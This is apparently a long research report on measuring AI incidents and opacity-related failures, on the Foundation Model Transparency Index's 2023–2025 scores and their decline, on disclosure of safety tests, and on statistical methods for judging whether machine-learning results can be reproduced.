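No comparable total exists for 2026 yet, only a count of new entries. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new entries from May to July, compared with 108 from November 2025 to January 2026. By late September the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's front page was number 1697. But entries can be added years after the event. The May to July batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and at least 15 entries about Kosovo, which Atherton found by going back through local reporting for cases the international press had missed. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure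 of how often harm occurred.

In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, Atherton attributes part of the rise to increased media scrutiny. Atherton adds that journalists cover only some incidents, and that not all of those reach the database.

Whether AI incidents appear to be growing depends on the measure. The monthly count in the OECD's monitor peaked at 435 in January 2026, and by early December the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Yet the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey also surveyed business leaders, though not in China. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported at least one AI incident, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

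AI incidents of some kind are probably increasing, since both the manual and the automated collections show a steep rise. It is unclear how much of that rise comes from more harm and how much from more use or more reporting.

### Why the totals do not measure opacity

A total includes incidents of every kind, such as scams, car crashes and invented legal citations. A reader looking for those involving opacity might use the MIT taxonomy's transparency label. It is grouped under AI system safety, failures and limitations, along with labels for AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, AI welfare, and lack of capability or robustness.

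The AI Incident Database's page for the MIT taxonomy lists 261 of the 988 classified incidents under that heading. Of the 261, 253 are labeled "lack of capability or robustness". That leaves at most eight incidents, or 0.8% of the 988, for transparency and the three other labels combined.

The transparency label's share of under 1% doesn't show how often opacity matters, because each incident gets only one main risk label. An incident labelled "fraud" or "unfair discrimination" can't also be counted under transparency. Most of the other labels describe what went wrong or who suffered, whereas opacity usually helps an error to enter or persist. The Epic sepsis model would most naturally go under lack of capability, and the Dutch benefits model under discrimination. Those labels would be reasonable, but they wouldn't record the missing independent test or the inaccurate answer to the regulator.

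The MIT field for causes has the same problem, because it also allows only one answer. It records whether the main cause was an AI, a human or something else. Of the 988 incidents, 699 are attributed to AI, 281 to humans and 8 to something else. For the lender whose analyst trained a model on a skewed file, someone classifying the incident could reasonably choose "AI", because the model gave the wrong scores, or "human", because a person chose the data. Neither label would show that the source of the file was unrecorded.

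The transparency label is also narrower than opacity. It covers difficulty in understanding or explaining how a system reaches decisions, so it is a poor fit for missing records of training data or training runs that nobody can repeat. Even if classifiers applied the label perfectly, its count would omit many failures that poor records helped cause.

A tracker could record several causes for each incident. The MIT tracker does not, but it already does something similar for harm. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that the tracker rates each incident in 13 harm categories, so a single scam can count as both a financial and a psychological harm.

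Counting incidents with missing basic facts is also a poor way to measure failures caused by opacity. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Many of these are scams on social media, where reporters can name the platform but not the tool that made the fake video. The missing name makes the incident harder to study, but the victim would probably have lost the money even if the tool had been fully documented. Counting such cases as opacity-related would produce a steep upward trend that mostly reflected the growth of deepfakes.

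### Two studies that come closer

In *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) at the Open Data Institute and King's College London studied what the public can learn about the data behind AI systems involved in incidents. They searched the AI Incident Database for incidents between January 2022 and March 2024 whose reports mentioned data, and found 135. After they removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, 54 systems remained.

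They could not identify the model responsible for 29 of the 54. These mostly involved self-driving vehicles, face recognition and recommendation systems. They could identify the model in the other 25, which mainly involved chatbots and image generators. They scored those models on ten indicators of data transparency, such as whether the developer had disclosed the data's size, sources and licences. The average score was 2 out of 10. Nine models scored zero, and no developer had disclosed data licences.

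The study gives good evidence that an outsider investigating such an incident will often get stuck early. It may understate the problem, because the 23 incidents removed for lack of a named, usable system were probably among the hardest to investigate. But some of the 29 may involve less secrecy than they seem to, because a recommendation system can combine many models, so there may be no single one to name.

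But the scores don't show whether missing information contributed to the incidents, because the developers may have had the information without publishing it. The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that systems involved in incidents are more opaque than others. The ten prominent models in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from which Worth and colleagues took their indicators, also averaged 20% on data, although some of the same model families appear in both sets. One researcher did the sampling and scoring from public documents alone and did not ask companies to check the results. Worth and colleagues also pooled the whole period, so their averages cannot show a trend.

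In the Waterloo study, two researchers examined the causes of 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository. They found organisational causes in 117 incidents (58%), human causes such as deliberate misuse in 69 (34%) and technical causes in 25 (12%). Smaller numbers involved developers' design choices or governments, and 15 reports gave no information about the cause. The numbers add up to more than 202 because some incidents had more than one kind of cause.

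The leading organisational cause was "lack of informed consent/transparency". This shows that withheld information is common in incidents of this type, but it does not supply the measurement that the trackers lack. The category mostly concerns companies that collected people's data, or trained models on it, without telling them or asking permission. In many of these cases people complained about the secrecy itself, and there was no separate malfunction for it to hide. The category would also cover consent problems that involve no secrecy, such as a company openly announcing that it will train on users' photographs and giving them no choice.

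*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* discusses some clearer examples of opacity under legal non-compliance. In four incidents, developers refused to correct false outputs and withheld details of the system's design, evaluation and operation from government agencies. A count of opacity-related failures based on the transparency category would therefore wrongly include many cases and miss some relevant ones.

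The sample limits the result further. It consists of reports that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethics issues, where a lack of consent is bound to be common, so the 58% cannot stand for AI incidents in general. A check of 20 reports without those labels found 12 that also met the study's definitions. The study acknowledges that causes inside organisations are under-represented, because developers and the organisations using their systems rarely disclose incidents. A cause like the lender's overwritten file would never reach a public repository. The incidents span two years, but the study reports the causes for both years together and stopped collecting before the end of 2024.

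### Designing a valid trend measure

A usable measure would start with a fixed set of incidents, because editors keep adding old events for years. Comparing 2024 with 2025 in today's database gives 2024 an extra year to accumulate entries. A fairer comparison takes the 2024 incidents that were in the database by the end of 2025 and the 2025 incidents that were in it by the end of 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a chart of reporting lag, the time between an incident and its first published report, which can help researchers choose the cut-off. Using the same cut-off for each year does not correct for changes in what journalists cover or editors look for, so researchers should also repeat the analysis without obvious clusters such as the Kosovo entries.

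The next step is to write a codebook, the rules for assigning causes. It should allow several causes per incident, so that coders can record skewed data, weak oversight and opacity for the same failure. Coders should apply the same test for opacity as in a single investigation, marking it as a contributing cause only if they can say who lacked which information and what difference having it would have made. They should also record whether the gap lay in documentation, in repeating the training or in tracing the model's decisions.

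The rules must then stay the same for every year. If coders work through the incidents in date order and get better at spotting opacity, their improvement will look like growth. Shuffling the incidents before coding avoids this. Sidhu and colleagues observe that categories can become outdated as technology changes, but that revising them breaks comparisons over time. After any revision, it is safest to recode the earlier incidents as well.

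"Unknown" needs to be a separate answer from "no". Paeth and colleagues point out that even developers cannot recover some facts, for instance when logs were never kept or were destroyed. If coders have to choose between yes and no, they will tend to record unknown facts as "no", or as "yes" if they regard the lack of information itself as opacity.

Two people should code every incident independently, and the researchers should measure their agreement before the coders discuss their differences. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) shows that independent coding is feasible. Two of its authors each assigned one or more types of failure to all 874 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, working in rounds of 100 and resolving disagreements as they went. Discussion makes the final labels cleaner, but it doesn't show whether another pair of coders would have reached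 the same ones.

Simple percentage agreement is a poor test for a rare cause, because two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of incidents on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

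*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations and others respond to AI incidents, shows why the correction matters. Both coders applied a label about board structure and oversight to 10 of 300 items, only one coder applied it to 7, and neither applied it to 283. They agreed 97.7% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 91.4%, so kappa was only 0.73. That is still fairly good, but much less impressive than 97.7% suggests. A high average across all labels could hide much worse agreement on opacity, so researchers should report kappa for that label separately. They should do the same when a language model does the coding.

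Finally, the count of opacity-related incidents needs a denominator. Researchers can divide it by all reported incidents to see whether opacity contributes to a growing share of failures, or by the amount of AI use to see whether such failures are becoming more frequent relative to use. No single unit of use suits every kind of AI, so it makes sense to calculate the rate per use for one type of system at a time, for example per million loan applications or hospital stays that a model scored.

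### A worked example

Suppose two coders apply these rules to the 233 incidents from 2024 and the 362 from 2025. Those totals are real, but the coding results in the table are invented.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All incidents | 233 | 362 |
| Opacity contributed | 20 | 30 |
| Opacity did not contribute | 93 | 122 |
| Unknown | 120 | 210 |
| Cases as a share of all incidents | 8.6% | 8.3% |
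| Cases as a share of incidents with a known answer | 17.7% | 19.7% |

The number of cases rises by 50%, from 20 to 30, but the total number of incidents rises by 55%, so the cases' share of all incidents falls from 8.6% to 8.3%. This fall is too small to be good evidence of a real decline. If the incidents were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change in share would run from a fall of about 4.9 percentage points to a rise of about 4.3. News coverage is far from a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

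Leaving out the unknowns reverses the trend, and the share rises from 17.7% to 19.7%. The rise could be real, or it could reflect a change in which incidents journalists managed to explain. There are also so many unknowns that almost any result is possible. If opacity contributed to all of them, the shares would be 60% in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Researchers should therefore publish the number of unknowns beside the trend, and put any extra effort into resolving them before coding more incidents.

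Now suppose that people used the relevant systems twice as much in 2025. Thirty cases over twice the use is equivalent to 15 over the original use, so the rate of such failures per use falls by a quarter, even though more people are affected.

The share of opacity-related incidents can also change because the mix of incidents changes, even if opacity doesn't. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that fraud and manipulation made up a growing proportion of incidents from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell. It also finds that around half of reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voice or images. If most of the extra incidents in 2025 were deepfake scams, they would lower the share of opacity-related cases even if record-keeping by lenders and hospitals got worse. Calculating the share separately for systems that make decisions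 about people would reveal this.

### Whether anyone has measured the growth

None of these trackers or studies has measured growth in failures that opacity caused or contributed to. The trackers count reported incidents over time but do not record opacity as one cause among several. Worth and colleagues measured what the public could find out, and the Waterloo researchers coded causes but did not compare years. There is therefore no sound basis for saying whether opacity-related failures are increasing, stable or falling.

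A research team could begin to fill the gap by coding the incidents in the AI Incident Database, which anyone can download. The coding would probably leave many unknowns, and companies and public bodies hold most of the records that could resolve them.

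## Measuring how much AI developers disclose

Companies hold most of the records that could show whether opacity contributed to a failure, so it matters how much they publish. The best-known attempt to measure this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) with researchers from other universities. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The index covers only publicly available information, so a company with excellent private records can still score badly.

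The index has had three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have been released by early December 2026. The paper on the latest edition also appeared in a journal as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), so a citation dated 2026 may well refer to the 2025 scores.

### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is based on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Each has a definition and notes on what counts as an adequate answer. Of the 100, 34 cover what went into the model (data, computing power, money), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses it and how the company handles misuse.

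Every indicator is worth one point, so publishing an organisation chart counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests. For studying failures, particular indicators are more useful than the total. One is whether the company explains how it labels and retires versions of its model, which outsiders need to know to work out which version was running when something went wrong. In 2025 Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not explain this.

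Next, the researchers choose the companies. For 2025 they contacted 23, and seven agreed to write a report on their flagship model. The researchers added six of the others that they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The remaining ten did not take part. One replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

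The seven companies had four weeks to answer all 100 questions and could request up to two more weeks. For the other six, the researchers wrote the reports from company websites, technical papers, model cards and regulatory filings. They also had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on 8. Some of what it found only looked relevant, so people had to check all of it.

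Two researchers then scored each company on each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. The average score at this stage was about 31 out of 100, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. Correcting for this gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.75, which is fairly good.

Finally, each company saw its draft scores and had a week to send a first response, which often led to longer discussions by email or video call. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. These changes raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

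### Scoring one indicator

One indicator is whether the developer measures and discloses train-test overlap, which is how much of the test material was also in the model's training data. Overlap is a form of data leakage, because a model trained on the test questions may be recalling the answers.

Suppose a developer's report says that it "took care to keep test questions out of the training data". The scorers find no published measurement of this, so they give 0. During the response period, the company points them to an appendix, which states that 4% of the questions in its main mathematics test also appear word for word in the training data. This meets the indicator's definition, so they change the score to 1. An overlap of 40% would also score 1, because the score depends on disclosure and not on how good the test was. A company that had measured the overlap but did not publish it would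 get 0.

None of the 13 companies earned this point in 2025. Twelve of them had published results of capability tests, but none adequately explained how much leakage might have inflated the scores.

A company can also earn a point without making the information public. Since 2025, it can do so by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it. For example, a developer that rents its computers may depend on the cloud provider for energy figures. The researchers also generally give the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the contract. This seems fair to the companies, but it doesn't help an investigator who needs the information.

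### What companies disclose least

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which met six indicators that no other company met.

Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, averaging 15%. Eight of the 13 disclosed nothing about the data's size, languages or subject matter, and gave outsiders neither access to it nor enough detail to recreate it. Averages were also low for statistics on how people use the models (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' impact (29%). Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models had cost to build.

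Companies did much better on documents that customers and lawyers expect. All 13 companies published terms of use, a change log and a list of prohibited uses.

Disclosure about testing falls in between. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM also published the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. According to Wan and colleagues, companies may publish capability results because these help sell the product, whereas publishing known risks could expose them to lawsuits.

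### Whether disclosure really fell

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition of the index, in which the average score fell by 17 points. The fall may reflect less disclosure, as the title suggests, or the researchers' changes to the list of companies, the indicators and some of the reporting arrangements. Any of these changes could move the average even if each company was willing to publish as much as before.

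The list of companies is the easiest to correct for, because nine companies appear in both editions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 | Company |
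| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |

The range for AI21 Labs reflects Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which gives its drop only as less than 10 points. (Wan and colleagues in places give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 for 2025, but only 46 and 31 produce their published average.)

The scores of the nine companies assessed in both years fell by an average of between 5.2 and 6.1 points, about a third of the headline fall. Roughly half of the headline fall comes from four newly scored companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Their average of 21.5 lowered the 2025 average from 49.2 to 40.7. The remaining 3 points or so come from the departure of five companies that had scored better than the other nine in 2024.

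Comparing the same nine companies removes the effect of the changed company list but not of the changed indicators. Of the 100 indicators, nine are unchanged, 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new. Many are stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the last stages of development. Other changes made points easier to get, such as asking for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. Overall, the changes probably lowered scores, since the researchers set out to make the indicators more demanding, but nobody has measured by how much. An average for the nine unchanged indicators would help, though a single answer would move a company's result by 11 percentage points. Wan and colleagues use these indicators to compare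 what companies wrote in different years but do not give an average.

Who wrote the reports also greatly affects the result. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but the researchers had to write Anthropic's and Mistral's in 2025. Without those two, the average score fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 points. Five of the other seven companies still scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset their losses. Leaving out Mistral may hide a real decline, however, because anyone could download the weights of its 2024 flagship model but not those of its 2025 flagship. Companies also disclose less when they decline to write a report, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to write one fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

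The 2024 average was itself unusually high. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported a rise of 21 points from the first edition on the same 100 indicators, but the two editions gathered information differently. In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public, whereas in 2024 companies could publish new information in their reports, and did so on an average of 16.6 indicators. Six companies appear in all three editions, and their average was still about 7 points higher in 2025 than in 2023. Only Meta and OpenAI scored lower in 2025 than in 2023, going from the most transparent of the six to the least.

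Based on these scores, several of the most influential developers probably disclose less than they did in 2024, while a few companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more. The 17-point fall is not a good estimate of how much disclosure declined across the industry.

### Disclosures that companies dropped

Individual cases are in some ways better evidence than the averages, because they compare one company's answers to much the same question over time. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it did not name a provider. AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, and it referred readers to its computing providers' sustainability programmes for environmental information.

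Meta listed the kinds of content it trained Llama 2 to treat as risky, including criminal activity and unqualified medical advice. It published neither a similar list nor a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI explained in GPT-4's system card how its reviewers and automated filters detected misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. In the equivalent passage for o3, OpenAI says little more than that the model can refuse some requests for images.

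Amazon's case is the most directly relevant to failures, because a customer whose product suddenly gets worse needs to know whether the underlying model has changed. In 2024 Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models, which might perform differently on their tasks, and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it did not publish a versioning protocol for its newer Nova models, although it labels each model with its life-cycle stage.

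These comparisons usually involve different models, so a company could argue that it withdrew nothing and only published less about a new product. Either way, anyone investigating the new product has less information. Wan and colleagues presented the cases as examples and did not count how many disclosures companies dropped or added overall.

### Effort, truth and secrecy

The index may reward companies for the effort they put into reporting, since the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the other six averaged 25. Wan and colleagues accept that effort strongly affects the scores, but add that companies unwilling to write a report may also be less open in general. They test this with six indicators that a company can meet only by releasing something the researchers could have found anyway, such as the model's weights or its terms of use. The report-writing companies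 met 4.6 of the six on average and the others met 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller than the one in total scores, which suggests that effort accounts for a good part of the difference between the two groups.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. When effort leads a company to publish something, the public learns more, so the score is still a reasonable measure of what outsiders can find out. It is a weaker measure of changes in a company's attitude. Discussions with the researchers raised the average 2025 score by 9.7 points, more than the average change between editions for the nine returning companies.

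The researchers do not audit the companies' answers, which is a more serious problem for anyone investigating failures. They judge whether a statement is specific enough to earn the point, and the procedure they describe has no step for comparing it with the company's internal records, so a false number in the right format would presumably earn the point too. IBM, for instance, put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. Wan and colleagues note that outsiders would find such a figure very difficult to estimate.

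The closest response to this is the 2025 edition's stricter standard for reproducible tests. A company now earns those points only if it publishes its code and prompts so that others can check the results. Only AI21 Labs and IBM did this for capability tests, so for most published results, readers still largely have to trust the developer.

Companies also argue that some secrecy is legitimate. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and data, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. It also warned that describing its training data could help people poison it. Anthropic described the information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. The index gives no credit for such reasons unless a contract forbids disclosure, so a company with a strong case for secrecy loses the same point as one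 that did not answer.

Wan and colleagues reply that companies can often disclose useful information with little harm to themselves. Eight of the 13, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft, even though one would expect them to be especially cautious about that subject. They also cite IBM, which earned every point on data, computing power and other inputs, as evidence that secrecy is largely a choice. The security example is persuasive but limited. The IBM example is weaker, because competitors have less to gain from learning how to build a $10 million model than from learning how to build one of the most capable models in the world. Wan and colleagues leave open when, in general, transparency conflicts with other values. It seems best to read a low score as a measure of what the public does not know, and to judge separately whether the company had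 a good reason for not disclosing it.

### Measures of openness and safety testing

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also reports an Openness Index, in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis rates models on how freely people may use them and how much their developers have published about the data and methods. The rating helps people who want to run or rebuild a model, but the part about free use is a poor guide to disclosure. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek's model, for example, without knowing what data went into it. In the 2025 transparency scores, the five companies whose flagship models had downloadable weights averaged 50, against 35 for the eight whose models did not. That lead is due entirely to AI21 Labs and IBM. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30, while Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights.

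SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed how often Chinese developers publish safety-test results for the specific models they release. Reuters reported the findings on 9 October 2026, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises that report. The review covered 857 models that nine leading companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases (3.6%), and the result was available at or before launch in only nine (1.1% of all models). It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could tie to the model.

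The companies may have tested more than 3.6% of their models and kept some results private. The percentage also depends on what counts as a release. If a company publishes one thorough evaluation of its main model and then releases nine small variants without results, it scores 10%, although the variants may add little risk. The published figures also pool almost six years of releases, so readers cannot tell from them whether Chinese companies are becoming more or less open.

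The figures also do not compare Chinese companies with others. The transparency index allows a rough comparison, because one of its indicators is whether each developer tested its flagship for risks before release and published the results at release. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not meet this indicator in 2025, and neither did Amazon, Google, Meta or xAI. Publishing safety results late or not at all is therefore common among American developers too, but the index covers only one flagship per company, which is too few to tell whether the practice is as common as among the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted.

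## Judging whether a machine-learning result can be reproduced

A published test result is more valuable if others can reproduce it. Outsiders can judge this by scoring the documentation (checking the paper against a list of what another team would need), rerunning the original code on the original data, or reimplementing the method by writing new code from the published description.

Checking a paper's documentation takes far less time than trying to reproduce its result. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, needed about 20 minutes to record 26 features of each paper, but one reimplementation took four and a half years of on-and-off work. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, allowed 40 hours for each paper they tried to reproduce and ran out of time on more than half.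 It makes sense to start with the documentation and attempt a reproduction only if the decision at stake justifies the time.

### Scoring the documentation

Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, scored 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They used 27 yes-or-no questions, 25 of which cover the raw data, the tools that extracted it, the processed data, the analysis tools and the results. For each of these, the scorer asks whether the paper identifies it, describes it and makes it available, whether it is likely to stay available, and whether others could adapt it. The other two questions are about the model's settings. Dividing the total by 27 gives a score between 0 and 1. Some papers scored close to 1, while others lacked nearly everything. Almost half gave so little information that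 they would be difficult to reproduce.

A high score shows that another team would have what it needs to try reproducing the result, but not that the code works. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) examined 640 papers and found that the badges conferences award for shared artefacts often showed only that the files existed, not that the code would run as described.

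Like the transparency index, these scores usually give every item the same weight, which can mislead. Gundersen and colleagues listed the problems they met in 22 papers. In five cases the dataset named in the paper did not match the version online, and in four the paper did not describe how the data was divided for training and testing. They could not reproduce any paper with either problem. Unspecified random seeds and unclear code versions turned up only in papers they did reproduce. Seeds may still matter, because the researchers could notice a missing seed only if the authors had shared their code, and having the code probably helped more than the missing seed hurt.

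### Rerunning the released artefacts

A rerun that gives the reported result shows that the artefacts are complete enough to use and that the published figure was not mistyped or invented.

A rerun may fail only because a software library has changed since publication or because the team lacked the right hardware. If the researchers released only a trained model and the code for testing it, a successful rerun checks the test score but provides no evidence about the training. The score can also match when the code does something different from what the paper describes.

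Gundersen and colleagues started with 30 of the most cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and set aside eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware. Seven of the remaining 22 had public code and data. Five of these counted as successes and one as a partial success, which gives the often-quoted rate of 86%. The other 15 had public data only, so the researchers had to write the code themselves. One of these counted as a success and four as partial successes, a rate of 33%.

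Both rates use a lenient definition of success. A paper counted as a success if every experiment that the researchers completed agreed with it, and they did not manage to complete all the experiments in any of the seven papers with shared code.

### Comparing a rerun with the original

Because of randomness in training and differences in hardware, even a faithful rerun rarely gives exactly the original score. A team therefore needs several runs of each version, with different seeds, and has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. The approximate number of runs per version is

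n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores from run to run, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. The 2 accounts for the variation in both versions' scores.

If σ and δ are both 1 percentage point, then n = 2 × 2.8² = 15.68, so the team needs about 16 runs of each version, or 32 in all. To detect a difference of half a point, the team would need 63 runs of each. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain this kind of calculation for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If the team doesn't know σ, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating it from a pilot of, say, 10 seeds.

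Sixteen runs is not an especially cautious number. When σ equals δ, a run of the better version beats a run of the other about three times in four. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) treats that rate as typical of published improvements and arrives at 29 runs, mainly because it allows only a 5% chance of missing a real difference, compared with 20% for the figure of sixteen.

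After the runs, the team should report a confidence interval for the difference. If the original averages 93.0% and the rerun 92.5%, with 16 runs each and σ still at 1 point, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.2 to 1.2 points. This interval includes both zero and differences of more than 1 point, so the team has shown neither that the versions differ nor that they are practically the same.

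*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) recommends declaring two methods equivalent only if a 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. In the example, the interval runs from −0.1 to 1.1, which just fails. The paper also re-examines an earlier experiment by Knopov in which two methods had AUCs within 0.006 of each other after two runs each. The methods looked equivalent because the margin was 0.01, but with so few runs the test had only about a 3% chance of confirming it. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were truly identical. When σ equals δ, it requires about 18 runs per method.

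Often the original paper gives only one score, which should be compared with a prediction interval, an estimate of where one more run would fall. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had people rerun each experiment five times and accepted a published score if it lay within about three standard deviations of the reruns' average, or within 1% of the average if that range was wider. If five reruns score 91.2, 91.6, 91.8, 92.0 and 92.4, the prediction interval runs from 90.4 to 93.2, so a published 93.0 is compatible with them. A confidence interval for the average would run only from 91.2 to 92.4 and would wrongly suggest a discrepancy. The drawback of a prediction interval is that more erratic training widens it, which makes the test easier to pass.

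More runs can't make up for a small test set. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) re-examined a civil-war prediction model whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Its AUC was 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

### Reimplementing from the description

A successful reimplementation is stronger evidence of a general finding than a successful rerun, and it shows that the description was good enough to work from.

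Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). He counted an attempt as successful if it confirmed at least three quarters of a paper's claims, with some tolerance. For example, a measured speedup of 300 times would confirm a reported speedup of 700 times.

Papers that specified their settings were more likely to be reproduced. Whether the code had been released made no significant difference, which is less surprising given that Raff never used it. The date of publication made no significant difference either, so the study does not support the idea that a reproducibility crisis began recently.

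A failed reimplementation is a reason to ask a paper's authors questions, but only weak evidence that they were wrong. Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors, and succeeded in reimplementing 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. The most likely reason for the difference is that the replies supplied missing details, though Raff suggests that getting one may also have encouraged further effort. Raff never succeeded with a paper that needed a cluster of computers, and rarely suspected that a result was false. One person did all the work, often on methods chosen for a software library, and someone with a different background might have failed on different papers.

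### How much published research is reproducible

Nobody can rerun the experiments in the thousands of papers that the main AI conferences publish each year, so Coakley and colleagues had a language model check the documentation of 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The share with open data but no open code fell from 57% to 27%, and the rest used private data.

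They then applied the two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues:

- 2014: 0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33 = 0.28
- 2024: 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64

The estimated share of reproducible papers therefore more than doubled, from 28% to 64%. These estimates are based on documentation and are very uncertain because the rates behind them come from few papers. The 86% rate is 6 of 7 papers (95% confidence interval 49% to 97%), and the 33% rate is 5 of 15 (15% to 58%). The table shows how much the estimates depend on these rates.

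| Success rates used | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 86% with code and data, 33% with data only | 28% | 64% |
| Both rates at the bottom of their intervals | 14% | 35% |
| Both rates at the top of their intervals | 44% | 78% |
| Partial successes counted as failures (71% and 7%) | 12% | 48% |

The increase is more reliable than either estimate, because the same two rates apply to both years and an error in them moves both estimates. Even if the true rate were only 49% with code and 58% without, the estimate would still rise, from 39% to 47%.

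This assumes that the rates stayed the same for a decade, which is doubtful. In *ReproBridge*, Wang and colleagues checked 1,463 results from 36 papers published with code at the ICML 2026 conference. Their human reproducers got compatible numbers for 70%. For 12.5%, the code ran but the numbers disagreed. In most of the other cases, missing files, software conflicts or faulty code stopped them. The study excluded papers with unavailable artefacts or very expensive experiments, so the rate for all papers with code is probably lower. The test was also stricter than the earlier one, since it compared individual numbers rather than conclusions. Using 70% instead of 86% would lower the 2024 estimate to 54%.

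The calculation also counts every paper with private data as irreproducible, although nobody tested them. Among papers with open data, the estimate rises from 42% to 70%, so part of the overall increase comes from a fall in the share of papers that use private data.

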